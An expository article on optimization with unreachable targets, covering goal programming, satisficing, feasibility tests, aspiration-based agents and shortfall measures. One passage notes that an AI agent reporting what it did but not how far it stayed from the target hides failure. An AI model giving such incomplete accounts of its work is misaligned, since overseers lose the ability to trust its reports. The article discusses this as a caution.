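# How optimizers behave when the target cannot be reached

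## What it means for a target to be out of reach

In optimization, a target is a list of values, one for each quantity of interest, that an optimizer must reach or come close to. The optimizer can be a computer program, a planning office or a person, as long as it chooses among the available options by a fixed criterion. A target is out of reach when no option produces all the listed values, and the optimizer must then choose among options that miss it. Operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, has studied that choice since the 1950s.

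If three departments request 100, 200 and 300 from a budget of 200, then 400 of the 600 requested will go unmet however the treasurer divides the money. The treasurer could penalize the third department for requesting more than the whole budget, or favor it because it seems to need the money most. The treasurer could also pay the first department in full because its request is small, or cut every request by the same amount or the same percentage. An instruction to "come as close as possible to the requests" does not determine which option to choose until someone specifies how to measure closeness.

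### The terms

An *outcome* is the list of values that the quantities actually take, here the three awards $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$. The *feasible set* contains every outcome that the optimizer can bring about. The treasurer cannot award negative amounts, or more than 200 in total, so the feasible set consists of all awards with

$$x_1 \ge 0,\quad x_2 \ge 0,\quad x_3 \ge 0,\quad x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \le 200.$$

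The target $(100, 200, 300)$ violates the last condition and lies outside the set.

A *shortfall* is the amount by which an outcome misses the target on one quantity. If three departments request 100, 200 and 300 and receive 40, 60 and 100, their shortfalls are 60, 140 and 200. Since the departments want at least what they requested, an award above the request counts as a shortfall of zero: $s_i = \max(0,\, t_i - x_i)$, where $t_i$ is the request and $x_i$ is the award. Other kinds of goals need a different convention. *Goal Programming* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2010) distinguishes goals where more is better, goals where less is better (such as a pollution limit), and goals that call for an exact value, where a miss on either side counts.

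An outcome is *efficient*, or Pareto-optimal, if no feasible outcome is better in one quantity without being worse in another. If every department can always use more money, awards of 50, 50 and 50 are inefficient, because the unspent 50 could go to one of them. Any division that spends the full 200 is efficient, even one that gives everything to the first department, which asked for only 100.

The *ideal point* combines the best values each quantity could reach if the others were ignored. Each department could have 200 if the other two got nothing, so the ideal point is $(200, 200, 200)$. It can differ from the target, as it does here, where the first department requested less than 200 and the third requested more.

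A set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The treasurer's feasible set is convex. For example, $(100, 0, 100)$ is halfway between giving everything to the first department and giving everything to the third, and the budget permits it. If the 200 were a single indivisible grant, that split would not be feasible, and the set would not be convex.

### Maximizing, stopping and approaching

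Three instructions are easy to confuse: make a quantity as large as possible, stop once it reaches a given level, and bring it as close as possible to a given level.

The idea of stopping at a level comes from the economist Herbert Simon. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) objected that economic theory assumed people have far more knowledge and computing power than they do, and proposed a rule that needs less of both. One of his examples is a person selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as an acceptable price. That price is the seller's *aspiration level*, the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory prices. The seller accepts the first offer that reaches it, so offers of 16,000 and 25,000 dollars both qualify. Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller would prefer 25,000, and answered in part that offers often arrive one at a time and the seller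 must accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

The rule can also save a lot of work. Simon tried it on two chess positions in which a sequence of sixteen moves allows about $10^{24}$ variations. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. The name "satisficing" came slightly later. González-Pachón and Romero trace it to a 1956 paper in which Simon adopted a Northumbrian word that merges "satisfying" and "sufficing".

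Now suppose that the housing market is poor and the only offers are 9,000 and 14,000.

| Instruction | Offers of 16,000 and 25,000 | Offers of 9,000 and 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Get the highest price | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Stop once an offer reaches 15,000 | whichever comes first | no sale |
| Make the shortfall from 15,000 as small as possible | either | 14,000 |

If some offer reaches 15,000, stopping and approaching give the same result, because any offer with zero shortfall satisfies both. If every offer falls short, the stopping rule gives no answer, while approaching leads to 14,000, just as maximizing does. So for a single quantity, getting close to an unreachable level means getting as much as possible, and the instruction loses the stopping point that made it look moderate. With several quantities, there is no single one to maximize, so the result depends on the *measure of shortfall*,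 the rule that combines the shortfalls into the one number that the optimizer minimizes.

In Simon's account, a seller who cannot find a satisfactory option lowers the aspiration level until something qualifies, or widens the search to options not yet considered. The more persistent the chooser, the more they widen the search rather than lower the aspiration level. Simon noted that without some such adjustment, a satisfactory option is not guaranteed to exist or to be unique.

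Later writers have tended to merge lowering the target with getting as close to it as possible. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, attributes to Simon decision makers who come as close as possible to aspiration levels they cannot attain, and González-Pachón and Romero describe his view in similar words. Simon's 1955 paper has no such rule. The difference hardly matters for the house, since a seller who keeps lowering the price will end up with the bidder at 14,000, provided that the bidder waits. It matters a good deal when there are several quantities, because Simon requires each one to reach its own level but does not specify how far each level should fall relative to the others, which a treasurer with three requests needs to know.

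### Where the methods came from

Approaching a target became a mathematical method because of a problem about salaries. In *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming*, Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson (1955) set out to find a pay formula for executives in a division of General Electric. Charnes and Cooper (1975) recalled in *Goal programming and constrained regression* that the formula had to conform to the company's hierarchy and management's policies. With these constraints, nobody at the time could minimize the sum of squared deviations, the usual least-squares method, so the three minimized the sum of absolute deviations instead.

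Linear programming, the technique at their disposal, handles only straight-line relations, and an absolute value has a kink in it. They got round this by giving each goal two non-negative variables:

$$f_i(x) + n_i - p_i = t_i.$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the value attained, $t_i$ the target, $n_i$ the amount missing and $p_i$ the amount in excess. If $n_i$ and $p_i$ were both positive, one could reduce them equally and the equation would still hold, so minimizing $n_i + p_i$ drives at least one of them to zero. The sum then equals the absolute deviation, $|f_i(x) - t_i|$. Goal programming, the family of methods that grew out of this, still uses these variables. Its term for a shortfall is "unwanted deviation", meaning $n_i$ where more is better, $p_i$ where less is better, and both where the goal is an exact value.

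Charnes and Cooper, the founders of goal programming, date the method to about 1952 in *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations* (1975). They say it got its name some ten years later, in an appendix about problems with no solution in their linear programming textbook. González-Pachón and Romero reproduce the appendix's example, which is about loading machines. The production quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$ are subject to two limits, $3x_1 + 2x_2 \le 12$ and $5x_1 \le 10$, and two requirements, $x_1 + x_2 \ge 8$ and $x_2 - x_1 \ge 4$. The limits keep $x_1 + x_2$ at 6 or below, so no plan satisfies all four. Charnes and Cooper kept the limits as hard constraints and turned the requirements into goals.

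The best plan depends on what counts as a miss. If only the shortfalls $n_1 + n_2$ count, the best plan is $(0, 6)$: the total falls 2 short of 8, and the difference is 6, which exceeds 4. If exceeding 4 also counts as a miss, the best plan is $(0.8, 4.8)$, with a total of 5.6 and a difference of exactly 4. The two versions are therefore not equivalent, although González-Pachón and Romero treat them as if they were, writing the problem first with absolute values and then with $n_1 + n_2$.

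Methods that aim at the ideal point appeared in the early 1970s. In 1971 Salukvadze, working on decisions that unfold over time, proposed choosing the outcome with the smallest Euclidean distance from that point. *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems* (Yu, 1973) considers a group whose members each score the possible decisions by a utility function. It introduces a "utopia point", at which every member gets the best score attainable for that member alone, and studies the decisions that minimize the distance from it under a class of distance measures. Yu worked independently of Salukvadze, but *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution* (Yu and Leitmann, 1974) points out that Yu's approach includes Salukvadze's as a special case. Milan Zeleny developed a similar idea, compromise programming, also in 1973. He later made it an axiom that people prefer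 whatever is closer to their ideal, and *An Axiomatization of the Euclidean Compromise Solution* (Voorneveld and van den Nouweland) quotes him as calling this "the rationale of human choice". The axiom describes Simon's house seller poorly, because the seller has no ideal price in mind.

### Unreachable by construction or by accident

An ideal point is out of reach whenever the quantities conflict. It combines the separate maximum of each quantity, so no feasible outcome beats it on any of them. Voorneveld and van den Nouweland show that if the ideal point were feasible, it would be the only efficient outcome, because every other outcome would be worse on at least one quantity and better on none. So if two different outcomes are efficient, the ideal point is out of reach. In the budget example, $(200, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 200, 0)$ are both efficient, so $(200, 200, 200)$ cannot be feasible. When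 the ideal point is feasible, there is no need for a method of trading one quantity against another.

Engineers adopt such targets knowingly. *Hybrid Surrogate-Based Multi-Objective Optimization of Graded BCC Lattices* (2026) describes optimizing a lattice structure on four performance measures, two to maximize and two to minimize. The researchers find the best value of each measure separately and set all four values as goals, noting that the combination may not be attainable in practice. They then look for the design with the smallest weighted sum of deviations from these goals. Zeleny's "displaced ideal" method places the target far enough outside the feasible set to ensure that the closest outcome is efficient. Wierzbicki objects that goal setting loses its intuitive appeal if people may set only unrealistic goals.

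In goal programming, the target is whatever result would satisfy the decision-maker, who may not know what is achievable. The target may turn out to be easy to reach, barely reachable or impossible. *Mixed Integer Goal Programming for Personalized Meal Optimization with User-Defined Serving Granularity* (2026) compares ways of handling this in meal planning. One method accepted only meals within 5 percent of every nutrient target, and it found no acceptable meal in 140 of the test cases (51.9 percent). Goal programming returned a meal in every case, but missed the targets by more in the hard ones. The strict method looked more accurate only because its average excluded the cases it failed on. The test set included deliberately "ambitious" targets, so the 51.9 percent does not estimate how often ordinary users set impossible targets.

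Missing a target is riskier when the miss is accidental. Unlike someone who aims at an ideal point and expects to fall short, someone who expects to reach the target has little reason to think about how to measure a shortfall. Every sensible measure gives zero when the target is reachable, so a badly chosen one can go unnoticed for years, until the budget shrinks or the requests grow.

### What "predictable" means

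Suppose the treasurer uses an optimizer to make the division. The treasurer can predict the result only if the choice is unique, stable when the requests change a little, and never worse in every respect than an available alternative.

If two divisions tie for closest to the target, knowing the target and the measure is not enough to tell who loses, and the result may depend on the order in which a program examines them. Simon saw the same difficulty in chess. A player who finds a forced mate plays it without looking for another, and no theory predicts which mate the player will find first. Yu and Leitmann list uniqueness among the properties of the outcome closest to an ideal point, but it is guaranteed only under a convexity condition and only for some measures.

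Stability matters because requests are estimates. If the third department corrects its request from 300 to 301, the awards should change by about that much. A rule can give a unique result without being stable. For example, giving the whole budget to the largest request gives a unique result unless there is a tie, but if the two largest requests are 299 and 300, raising the smaller one by 2 moves the whole budget to a different department.

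Awards of 50, 50 and 50 fail the remaining test, since every department could have had more. This test is slightly weaker than efficiency. If the only options score $(3, 5)$ and $(3, 7)$ on two quantities, $(3, 5)$ passes because $(3, 7)$ is not better on both, but it is inefficient because it gives up 2 on the second quantity without gaining on the first. Wierzbicki considers the weaker test too weak for applications. In the budget example the test is equivalent to efficiency, because the treasurer can always split unspent money three ways.

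A predictable division can still be a bad one. For example, giving all 200 to the third department regardless of the requests passes all of these tests.

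## Testing whether the target can be reached

Before planners decide how to measure a shortfall, they can calculate whether the demands are compatible and, if not, which ones conflict. A treasurer can see at a glance that requests for 600 exceed a budget of 200, but nobody can tell by looking whether hundreds of demands are compatible, and finding the ones that conflict is harder still.

### Optimizing each quantity alone

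The test that needs the least computation is to find the ideal point by optimizing each quantity alone. A target that exceeds the ideal point on any quantity cannot be reached. In the budget example, no department can get more than 200, so the third department's request for 300 fails the test. A target can pass this test and still be out of reach. If the third department lowered its request to 200, every request would lie within the ideal point, but the total would still be 500, which exceeds the budget.

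The same calculations show what the best value of one quantity costs the others. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl (2000), in *Nadir Values*, consider ways of linking the points of a small network, where each way has three costs and lower is better. Eight ways are efficient, with costs of $(4,7,7)$, $(5,6,6)$, $(6,5,5)$, $(6,8,3)$, $(7,3,7)$, $(7,7,2)$, $(8,5,4)$ and $(11,3,6)$. Minimizing each cost in turn gives a "pay-off table":

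| Cost minimized | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Cost 2 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Cost 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

The table's diagonal contains the ideal point, $(4,3,2)$. The worst values that an efficient network can have are $(11,8,7)$, but taking the largest number in each column gives $(7,7,7)$. The 11 is missing from the table because $(7,3,7)$ and $(11,3,6)$ tie for the lowest cost 2 and only the first appears. The 8 is missing because $(6,8,3)$ does not have the lowest value of any single cost, although its costs 1 and 3 are both fairly low.

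With only two costs, the table is exact as long as the planner breaks ties by the other cost. The network with the lowest cost 1 then has the highest cost 2 of any efficient network, since one with a higher cost 2 would be worse on that cost and no better on cost 1. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) also proves this. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) notes that optimizing each quantity alone is not enough when there are more than two. The table can then understate the worst efficient values, or overstate them if a tie puts an inefficient outcome into it. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl report that the error can be arbitrarily large. Their remedy for three costs is to find the efficient outcomes for each pair of costs, discard those that are inefficient on all three costs together, and take the worst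 values among the rest.

These errors can mislead someone choosing a target. Judging by the table, a limit of 7 on cost 2 excludes no efficient network, but it actually excludes $(6,8,3)$.

### Finding the smallest relaxation

A more decisive test allows every demand to give way and finds the smallest total concession that makes them compatible. For the budget, the problem is to minimize $e_1 + e_2 + e_3$ subject to

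$$x_i + e_i \ge t_i,\quad e_i \ge 0,$$

with the awards $x_i$ still limited to 200 in total. The target is reachable if the minimum is zero and out of reach if it is positive. Here it is 400. Chinneck (2007), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, calls the $e_i$ elastic variables. They do the same job as the "amount missing" $n_i$ in goal programming.

Awards of $(100, 100, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 200)$ both require concessions of 400, and so does raising the budget to 600, if the treasurer can do that. The minimum of 400 therefore does not determine who should give way. A positive minimum also does not mean that somebody made a mistake. *Post-Infeasibility Analysis in Linear Programming* notes that a model without a solution may capture exactly what its builder meant, and develops methods for identifying which constraints to relax and by roughly how much.

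The solution with the smallest total violation can also break many demands. In cplex1, a test problem in Chinneck's tutorial, dropping one demand would have been enough, but the solution with the smallest total violation broke 212. Someone who has to renegotiate every broken demand would rather drop the one. But finding the fewest demands to drop is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case, whereas an ordinary linear program can find the smallest total violation if the demands are linear.

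### Proving that no solution exists

A treasurer who learns from a program that the smallest relaxation is 400 has to trust the program. A proof of infeasibility removes the need for trust. Adding the three requests gives

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \ge 100 + 200 + 300 = 600,$$

while the budget requires $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \le 200$. No division can do both. The same sum shows that concessions of less than 400 would not help, because the remaining requests would still exceed 200.

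Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that every infeasible set of them has a proof of this kind. Farina (2025), in *Separation as a proof system*, describes the recipe: multiply each inequality by some non-negative number and add the results, so that the variables cancel and leave a false statement. Formally, for any system $Ax \le b$, exactly one of these holds:

- some $x$ satisfies $Ax \le b$;
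- some list of multipliers $y \ge 0$ satisfies $A^\top y = 0$ and $b^\top y < 0$.

To put the budget in this form, we write the requests as $-x_1 \le -100$, $-x_2 \le -200$ and $-x_3 \le -300$. With a multiplier of 1 on each request and on the budget, the left sides cancel when we add the inequalities, leaving $0 \le -400$.

The multipliers need not be equal. The lecture notes *Farkas' lemma* give the system $2x - y + z \ge 2$, $-x + y - z \ge 0$ and $-y + z \ge 0$. The conflict is hard to spot, but adding the first inequality, the third, and twice the second gives $0 \ge 2$.

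If such multipliers exist, the system clearly has no solution. Farina gives a geometric proof of the harder converse, that the multipliers exist whenever there is no solution. The right-hand sides $b$ for which the system has a solution form a convex cone. If the actual $b$ lies outside the cone, a plane separates it from the cone, and the plane's coefficients are the multipliers.

The guarantee holds only for linear inequalities. Suppose the 200 is a single indivisible grant and two departments request 100 each. The treasurer cannot satisfy both, but the requests add up to exactly 200, so no weighted sum of the inequalities produces a contradiction. Chinneck warns that when constraints are nonlinear, a solver's failure to find a solution does not prove that none exists, since the solver might have succeeded from a different starting point.

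*How to use Farkas' lemma to say something important* (Andersen, 2013) explains that a proof of infeasibility also helps with repairs. A demand whose multiplier is zero plays no part in the contradiction that the proof identifies. A repair has to be large enough to remove that contradiction. Cutting each request by 50 would not be enough, because the total of 450 would still exceed the budget of 200. A problem can also contain several contradictions, so it may remain infeasible after one is removed. The third request, at 300, exceeds the budget by itself, and cutting it to 200 removes that conflict but leaves the total at 500.

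### Finding the demands that conflict

Withdrawing one of the three requests would not necessarily solve the treasurer's problem. Together they come to 600, and without the first, the other two still come to 500.

An *irreducible infeasible subset* is a set of demands that conflict but become compatible if you drop any one of them. If the treasurer treats the budget and the ban on negative awards as fixed, the requests contain two such subsets. One is the third request alone, and the other is the first two together, which come to 300. The treasurer has to relax at least one request in each subset.

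Chinneck describes a simple procedure, the deletion filter, for isolating one of these subsets. It removes each demand in turn and tests whether the rest are compatible, putting the demand back if they are and leaving it out if they still conflict. Starting with the first department, the filter leaves out the first and second requests, because the third is too large by itself. Removing the third leaves nothing to conflict, so the filter puts it back and returns it as the source of the conflict. In the reverse order, the filter discards the third request and returns the first two. Whether a department appears in the diagnosis therefore depends on its place in the list.

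Solvers have offered this kind of diagnosis since the 1990s. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes adding it to the solver SCIP. The paper cautions that a problem may have many irreducible subsets and that these tools generally do not guarantee finding the smallest.

Checking demands in pairs can miss a conflict among all of them. Suppose a planner wants a network with costs of at most 6, 6 and 4. Among the eight efficient networks, $(5,6,6)$ meets the limits on costs 1 and 2, $(6,8,3)$ meets those on 1 and 3, and $(8,5,4)$ meets those on 2 and 3, but no network meets all three. Chinneck suggests applying the same analysis to the ideal point, by demanding the best value of every quantity at once and isolating the conflicts. For the networks, this means demanding costs of at most 4, 3 and 2, and every pair of these demands conflicts.

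### Decisions taken in sequence

Working out what is reachable is harder when an agent acts in several steps and chance affects the results. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) provide a method in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. They want AI agents that complete a task without maximizing anything, because maximizing an imperfect objective can lead to extreme actions.

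In this setting, an agent moves through a finite number of states and never returns to an earlier one. Each move changes one or more quantities, and the *total* is the sum of these changes over all moves. The user gives the agent a target region called an *aspiration*, which is a convex set of acceptable values for the expected total, meaning the total averaged over chance events.

The method works backwards from the end, where nothing more can change and the only reachable future total is zero. For an earlier state $s$ and an action $a$, the reachable expected totals are

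$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(f(s,a,s') + V(s')\bigr).$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, $f$ is the immediate change, and $V(s')$ is the set of expected totals reachable from $s'$. The set $V(s)$ contains every expected total the agent can reach from $s$ by choosing among the actions, including at random.

*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* works through a two-step example with a single quantity, apples. An agent at home can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives before closing time with probability 2/3, or stay put. At the market it buys either three or six apples.

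| Position or action | Reachable expected number of apples |
|---|---|
| At the market | 3 to 6 |
| Walk | 3 to 6 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 |
| At home, before choosing | 0 to 6 |

An aspiration of 2.5 apples is therefore feasible, and an aspiration of 7 is not. Suppose the agent aspires to 2.5 and takes the bus. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the agent's aspiration on reaching the market becomes 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. It meets this by buying three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. If the bus is late, the agent gets none, so its overall average is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 3.75 = 2.5$. Adjusting a feasible aspiration this way at each step keeps it feasible in every state the agent reaches.

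With several quantities, the sets have more dimensions, and demands that are feasible separately can conflict. Suppose walking takes two hours, the bus one hour and staying at home none. The agent can average 5 apples or average one hour, but not both, because an average of one hour yields at most 4 apples. The exact sets can have complicated shapes, so Dima and colleagues approximate each with a simplex that lies inside it (a triangle, if there are two quantities). They then shift and shrink the aspiration to fit as the agent proceeds.

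Feasibility here means only that the target can be met on average, since no single trip yields 2.5 apples. An agent could meet a feasible aspiration by tossing a weighted coin at the start and then either maximizing or minimizing throughout. *Aspiration-based designs 2* warns that an agent told to restore the pre-industrial global temperature might randomize in this way between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Its algorithm therefore prefers intermediate actions where they are available. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the world, so an error in the bus timetable would make the computed range wrong.

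The method assumes that the initial aspiration includes at least one reachable value. Dima and colleagues start their search for suitable policies by finding such a value, and specify no fallback if there is none. In the apple example, an agent that aspires to 7 would need an action that yields at least 7, and none exists. Replacing 7 with the nearest reachable value, 6, would give the agent a reachable target but turn it into a maximizer.

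### When nobody runs the test

If the treasurer enters the requests as strict requirements, a solver reports that there is no solution. If the treasurer enters them as goals, the solver minimizes the shortfall and returns a division whether or not the money covers the requests. For the requests $(100, 200, 300)$, a solver that minimizes the sum of the shortfalls may return $(0, 0, 200)$, the same awards it would return if the departments had requested 0, 0 and 200. The two cases differ only in the remaining distance, which is 400 in the first and zero in the second. A program that passes on the awards without that number hides the failure, as does a controller or an AI agent that reports what it did but not how far it remained from the target.

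A non-zero distance proves that the target was out of reach only if the solver found the true minimum. That is a safe assumption for linear problems, apart from rounding errors. On a nonlinear problem, a solver can get stuck at a point where every small change increases the distance, even though the target can be reached from elsewhere.

When strict requirements cannot all be met, many solvers report that no solution exists but still print a set of values. Andersen calls it "common, but dangerous" to use those values to find the cause. Decades ago, the usual algorithm began by reducing the violations, so its final values made some sense as a guide. Newer algorithms can stop at values that are somewhat arbitrary and perhaps not much better than all zeros. A treasurer who mistook such values for the closest possible division could leave the whole 200 unspent.

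## Choosing how to measure the shortfall

Two planners with the same options and the same unreachable target can choose very different plans if one minimizes the sum of the shortfalls and the other minimizes only the largest.

### Three measures and their geometry

For shortfalls $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the usual measures are

$$L_1 = \sum_i s_i, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}, \qquad L_\infty = \max_i s_i,$$

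the sum, Euclidean and worst-case measures. Shortfalls of 30 and 40 come to 70 on the first, 50 on the second and 40 on the third.

The measures differ in how much a small improvement counts. Under the sum, reducing a shortfall by one unit is worth the same whether the shortfall is large or small. Under the Euclidean measure, the same reduction is worth more when the shortfall is larger. Under the worst-case measure, only an improvement to the largest shortfall counts.

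With two quantities, we can draw this with one quantity on each axis and the target at the upper right. Below and to the left of the target, outcomes with the same sum of shortfalls form a straight line that slopes down at 45 degrees. Those with the same Euclidean distance form a quarter circle around the target. Those with the same worst shortfall form two sides of a square, which meet where both shortfalls are equal. The best outcome under each measure is where its line, arc or square first touches the feasible set as it expands from the target.

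If the feasible set is a polygon, an advancing straight line first touches it at a corner, or along a whole edge if that edge has the same slope. The quarter circle can touch an edge at any point. The square usually touches an edge with its own corner, where the shortfalls are equal.

Suppose a builder wants 12 tons of sand at 10 dollars a ton and 9 tons of gravel at 20 dollars a ton. The order would cost 300 dollars, and the builder has 120.

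| Measure | Sand (tons) | Gravel (tons) | Shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 0 and 9 |
| Euclidean | 8.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 and 7.2 |
| Worst-case | 6 | 3 | 6 and 6 |

Ten dollars buys a ton of sand but only half a ton of gravel, so minimizing the sum of the shortfalls means buying only sand. Minimizing the Euclidean measure leaves shortfalls proportional to the prices, so the gravel shortfall is twice the sand shortfall. Minimizing the worst-case measure makes the two shortfalls equal, whatever the prices.

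Linear programming can minimize either the sum of the shortfalls or the largest shortfall. For the largest, one adds a variable $D$, requires $s_i \le D$ for every $i$, and minimizes $D$. The Euclidean measure requires quadratic programming.

### The budget example

The treasurer has a budget of 200 and requests from three departments for 100, 200 and 300. The smallest possible total shortfall is 400, the same as the smallest relaxation. All divisions that spend the whole budget and give no department more than it requested tie under the sum measure, because each has this total shortfall. Giving everything to the first department is worse, because 100 of it exceeds the request and reduces no shortfall.

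Minimizing the worst-case measure gives awards of $(0, 50, 150)$. Making all three shortfalls equal would set each at $400/3 \approx 133$, but the first department asked for only 100, so its award would have to be about $-33$. The treasurer cannot award less than zero, so the first department gets nothing and the other two share the 200. They asked for 500 between them, so they fall 300 short, or 150 each if the shortfall is split equally. No division does better, since bringing both of these shortfalls below 150 would cost more than 200.

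The Euclidean measure leads to the same division. The closest point on the plane $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 200$ again cuts each request by 133, which makes the first award negative. With that award set to zero, the closest remaining point cuts each of the other two requests by 150. Moving one unit of money from the third department to the first would then increase the sum of squared shortfalls, because it would subtract about $2 \times 100$ and add about $2 \times 150$.

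| Awards | Shortfalls | Sum | Euclidean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 50, 150) | 100, 150, 150 | 400 | 234.5 | 150 |
| (0, 0, 200) | 100, 200, 100 | 400 | 244.9 | 200 |
| (100, 100, 0) | 0, 100, 300 | 400 | 316.2 | 300 |
| (200, 0, 0) | 0, 200, 300 | 500 | 360.6 | 300 |

The Euclidean and worst-case measures give the same answer here because a unit of money reduces every department's shortfall equally. They gave different answers for the builder, who paid different prices for sand and gravel.

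A treasurer who chose the worst-case measure to be fair might be surprised that the first department, which requested the least, gets nothing. That department can be at most 100 short, while the other two are 150 short even when they share the whole budget. Both measures put more weight on large shortfalls, and a small request cannot produce one. As a percentage of the amount requested, the first department's shortfall would be the largest of the three, so the choice of units matters here as much as the choice of measure.

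### A worked example with penalties

Vitoriano and Romero (1999), in *Extended interval goal programming*, give an example in which the sum and worst-case measures lead to clearly different plans. A planner chooses $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, subject to $x_2 + x_3 \ge 10$ and $x_2 \ge 4$, and cares about three results:

$$g_1 = 3x_1 + 2.5x_2 + 2.5x_3,\quad g_2 = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 3.5x_3,\quad g_3 = 3.5x_1 + 5x_2 + 3.5x_3.$$

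The three results are percentages of their original targets. The first should reach 100, with a penalty of 1 for each point missing between 90 and 100 and 2 for each point missing below 90. The other two should stay at or below 110, with a penalty of 1 for each point between 110 and 120 and 2 for each point above 120. Raising $x_1$ helps meet the first goal but makes the other two harder to meet, and no plan avoids all penalties.

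Minimizing the total penalty gives $x = (19.71, 4, 6)$ and a total of 23.58. The first goal accounts for 21.71 of this, the second for about 1.86 and the third for nothing. From a slightly lower $x_1$, each unit increase raises the first goal by 3 points, which cuts its penalty by 6 at a rate of 2 per point. It also lowers the second goal by 4 points, which adds 4 at a rate of 1 per point, so the total falls by 2. This continues until $g_3$ reaches 110. Beyond that point, each unit also adds 3.5 to the third goal's penalty, and the total rises by 1.5. The optimizer therefore stops at the kink in the third goal's penalty, with the first goal still at about 84.

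Minimizing the largest penalty gives $x = (21.81, 5.45, 4.55)$, with a penalty of about 9.55 on each goal, including the third, which had none before. The worst penalty falls by more than half, and the total rises by about a fifth, to 28.63.

Vitoriano and Romero then reverse the rates, so that each of the first ten points of a miss adds 2 to the penalty and each further point adds 1. The plan with the lowest total now puts the entire penalty of 26.93 on the first goal. The worst-case plan does not change, because all three goals have the same penalty schedule and the largest miss still has the largest penalty. But its total is now 57.27, more than twice the minimum. If the penalty per point falls as a miss grows, minimizing the total tends to concentrate the shortfall on one goal.

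### Mixing the two measures

A planner who finds both plans too extreme might try to mix them. Vitoriano and Romero minimize

$$(1-\lambda)\,D + \lambda\,Z,$$

where $D$ is the largest penalty, $Z$ is the total and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With the original penalty rates, only four plans appear as $\lambda$ changes:

| $\lambda$ | Penalty on goal 1 | Penalty on goal 2 | Penalty on goal 3 | Total |
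|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.80 | 21.71 | 1.86 | 0 | 23.58 |
| 0.40 to 0.80 | 10 | 9.67 | 6.83 | 26.50 |
| 0.14 to 0.40 | 9.86 | 9.86 | 7 | 26.71 |
| below 0.14 | 9.55 | 9.55 | 9.55 | 28.63 |

The printed table puts the first two switches at about 0.82 and 0.42, but the model's own equations give 0.80 and 0.40.

Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.81 leaves the optimal plan unchanged, but lowering it from 0.81 to 0.79 cuts the penalty on the first goal from 21.71 to 10. $D$ and $Z$ are made up of straight-line pieces, so their mixture is too, and its minimum jumps from corner to corner as $\lambda$ changes. A planner who wants a penalty of about 15 on the first goal cannot get it by adjusting $\lambda$, because such plans are optimal only at exactly $\lambda = 0.80$, where all the plans between the first two rows tie.

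The mixing weight also has no obvious meaning, as Carrizosa and Romero-Morales (2001) object in *Combining Minsum and Minmax*. To move between the two measures, they instead give all the costs the same target $z$ and minimize the weighted sum of the amounts by which the costs exceed it. If $z$ is so low that every cost exceeds it under every option, this is the same as minimizing the weighted sum of the costs. If $z$ is the lowest level that some option can keep all the costs from exceeding, only the options that minimize the largest cost have no excess. The target has a plain meaning as the level below which the planner stops caring about a cost.

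Their example has four options and three costs, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A negative cost is a gain.

| Option | Costs | Weighted average | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, −1, 1 | 0.75 | 4 |
| B | −3, 3, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3.25, −0.25, 1.25 | 1 | 3.25 |
| D | 1, 2, 2 | 1.75 | 2 |

As the weight on the highest cost rises from 0 to 1, the mixture first selects A, then switches to B at 0.2 and to D at 3/7. It never selects C, which has the same average as B but a higher maximum. As the common target rises from −3 to 2, the other method also starts with A and ends with D, but it selects C in between, from −0.5 to 1.375.

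When an optimizer minimizes the sum of the shortfalls, its behavior depends on how far the target is out of reach. If the target is far out of reach, the optimizer minimizes the plain total, however uneven the result. If the target is only slightly too ambitious, quantities that reach it stop counting, and the optimizer reduces the shortfalls that remain.

### The compromise set

The three measures belong to one family, the Minkowski distances:

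$$L_p = \left(\sum_i s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the sum, and $p = 2$ gives the Euclidean measure. As $p$ grows, the largest shortfall dominates, and the limit is the worst-case measure. In compromise programming, which measures shortfalls from the ideal point, the *compromise set* is the stretch of efficient outcomes between the sum answer and the worst-case answer. If this set contains the answers for every $p$ between 1 and infinity, a planner unsure about $p$ can compute the two ends and ignore outcomes outside that range.

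Freimer and Yu (1976), in *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, showed that with two quantities, the answer moves steadily in one direction as $p$ increases. They interpret a small $p$ as emphasizing the group's total and a larger $p$ as giving more weight to each individual's regret. The builder's order moves steadily too, although its target is not an ideal point. It goes from 12 tons of sand and no gravel at $p = 1$ to 10 tons of sand and 1 of gravel at $p = 1.5$, then 8.4 and 1.8 at $p = 2$, about 6.9 and 2.6 at $p = 4$, and 6 and 3 in the limit.

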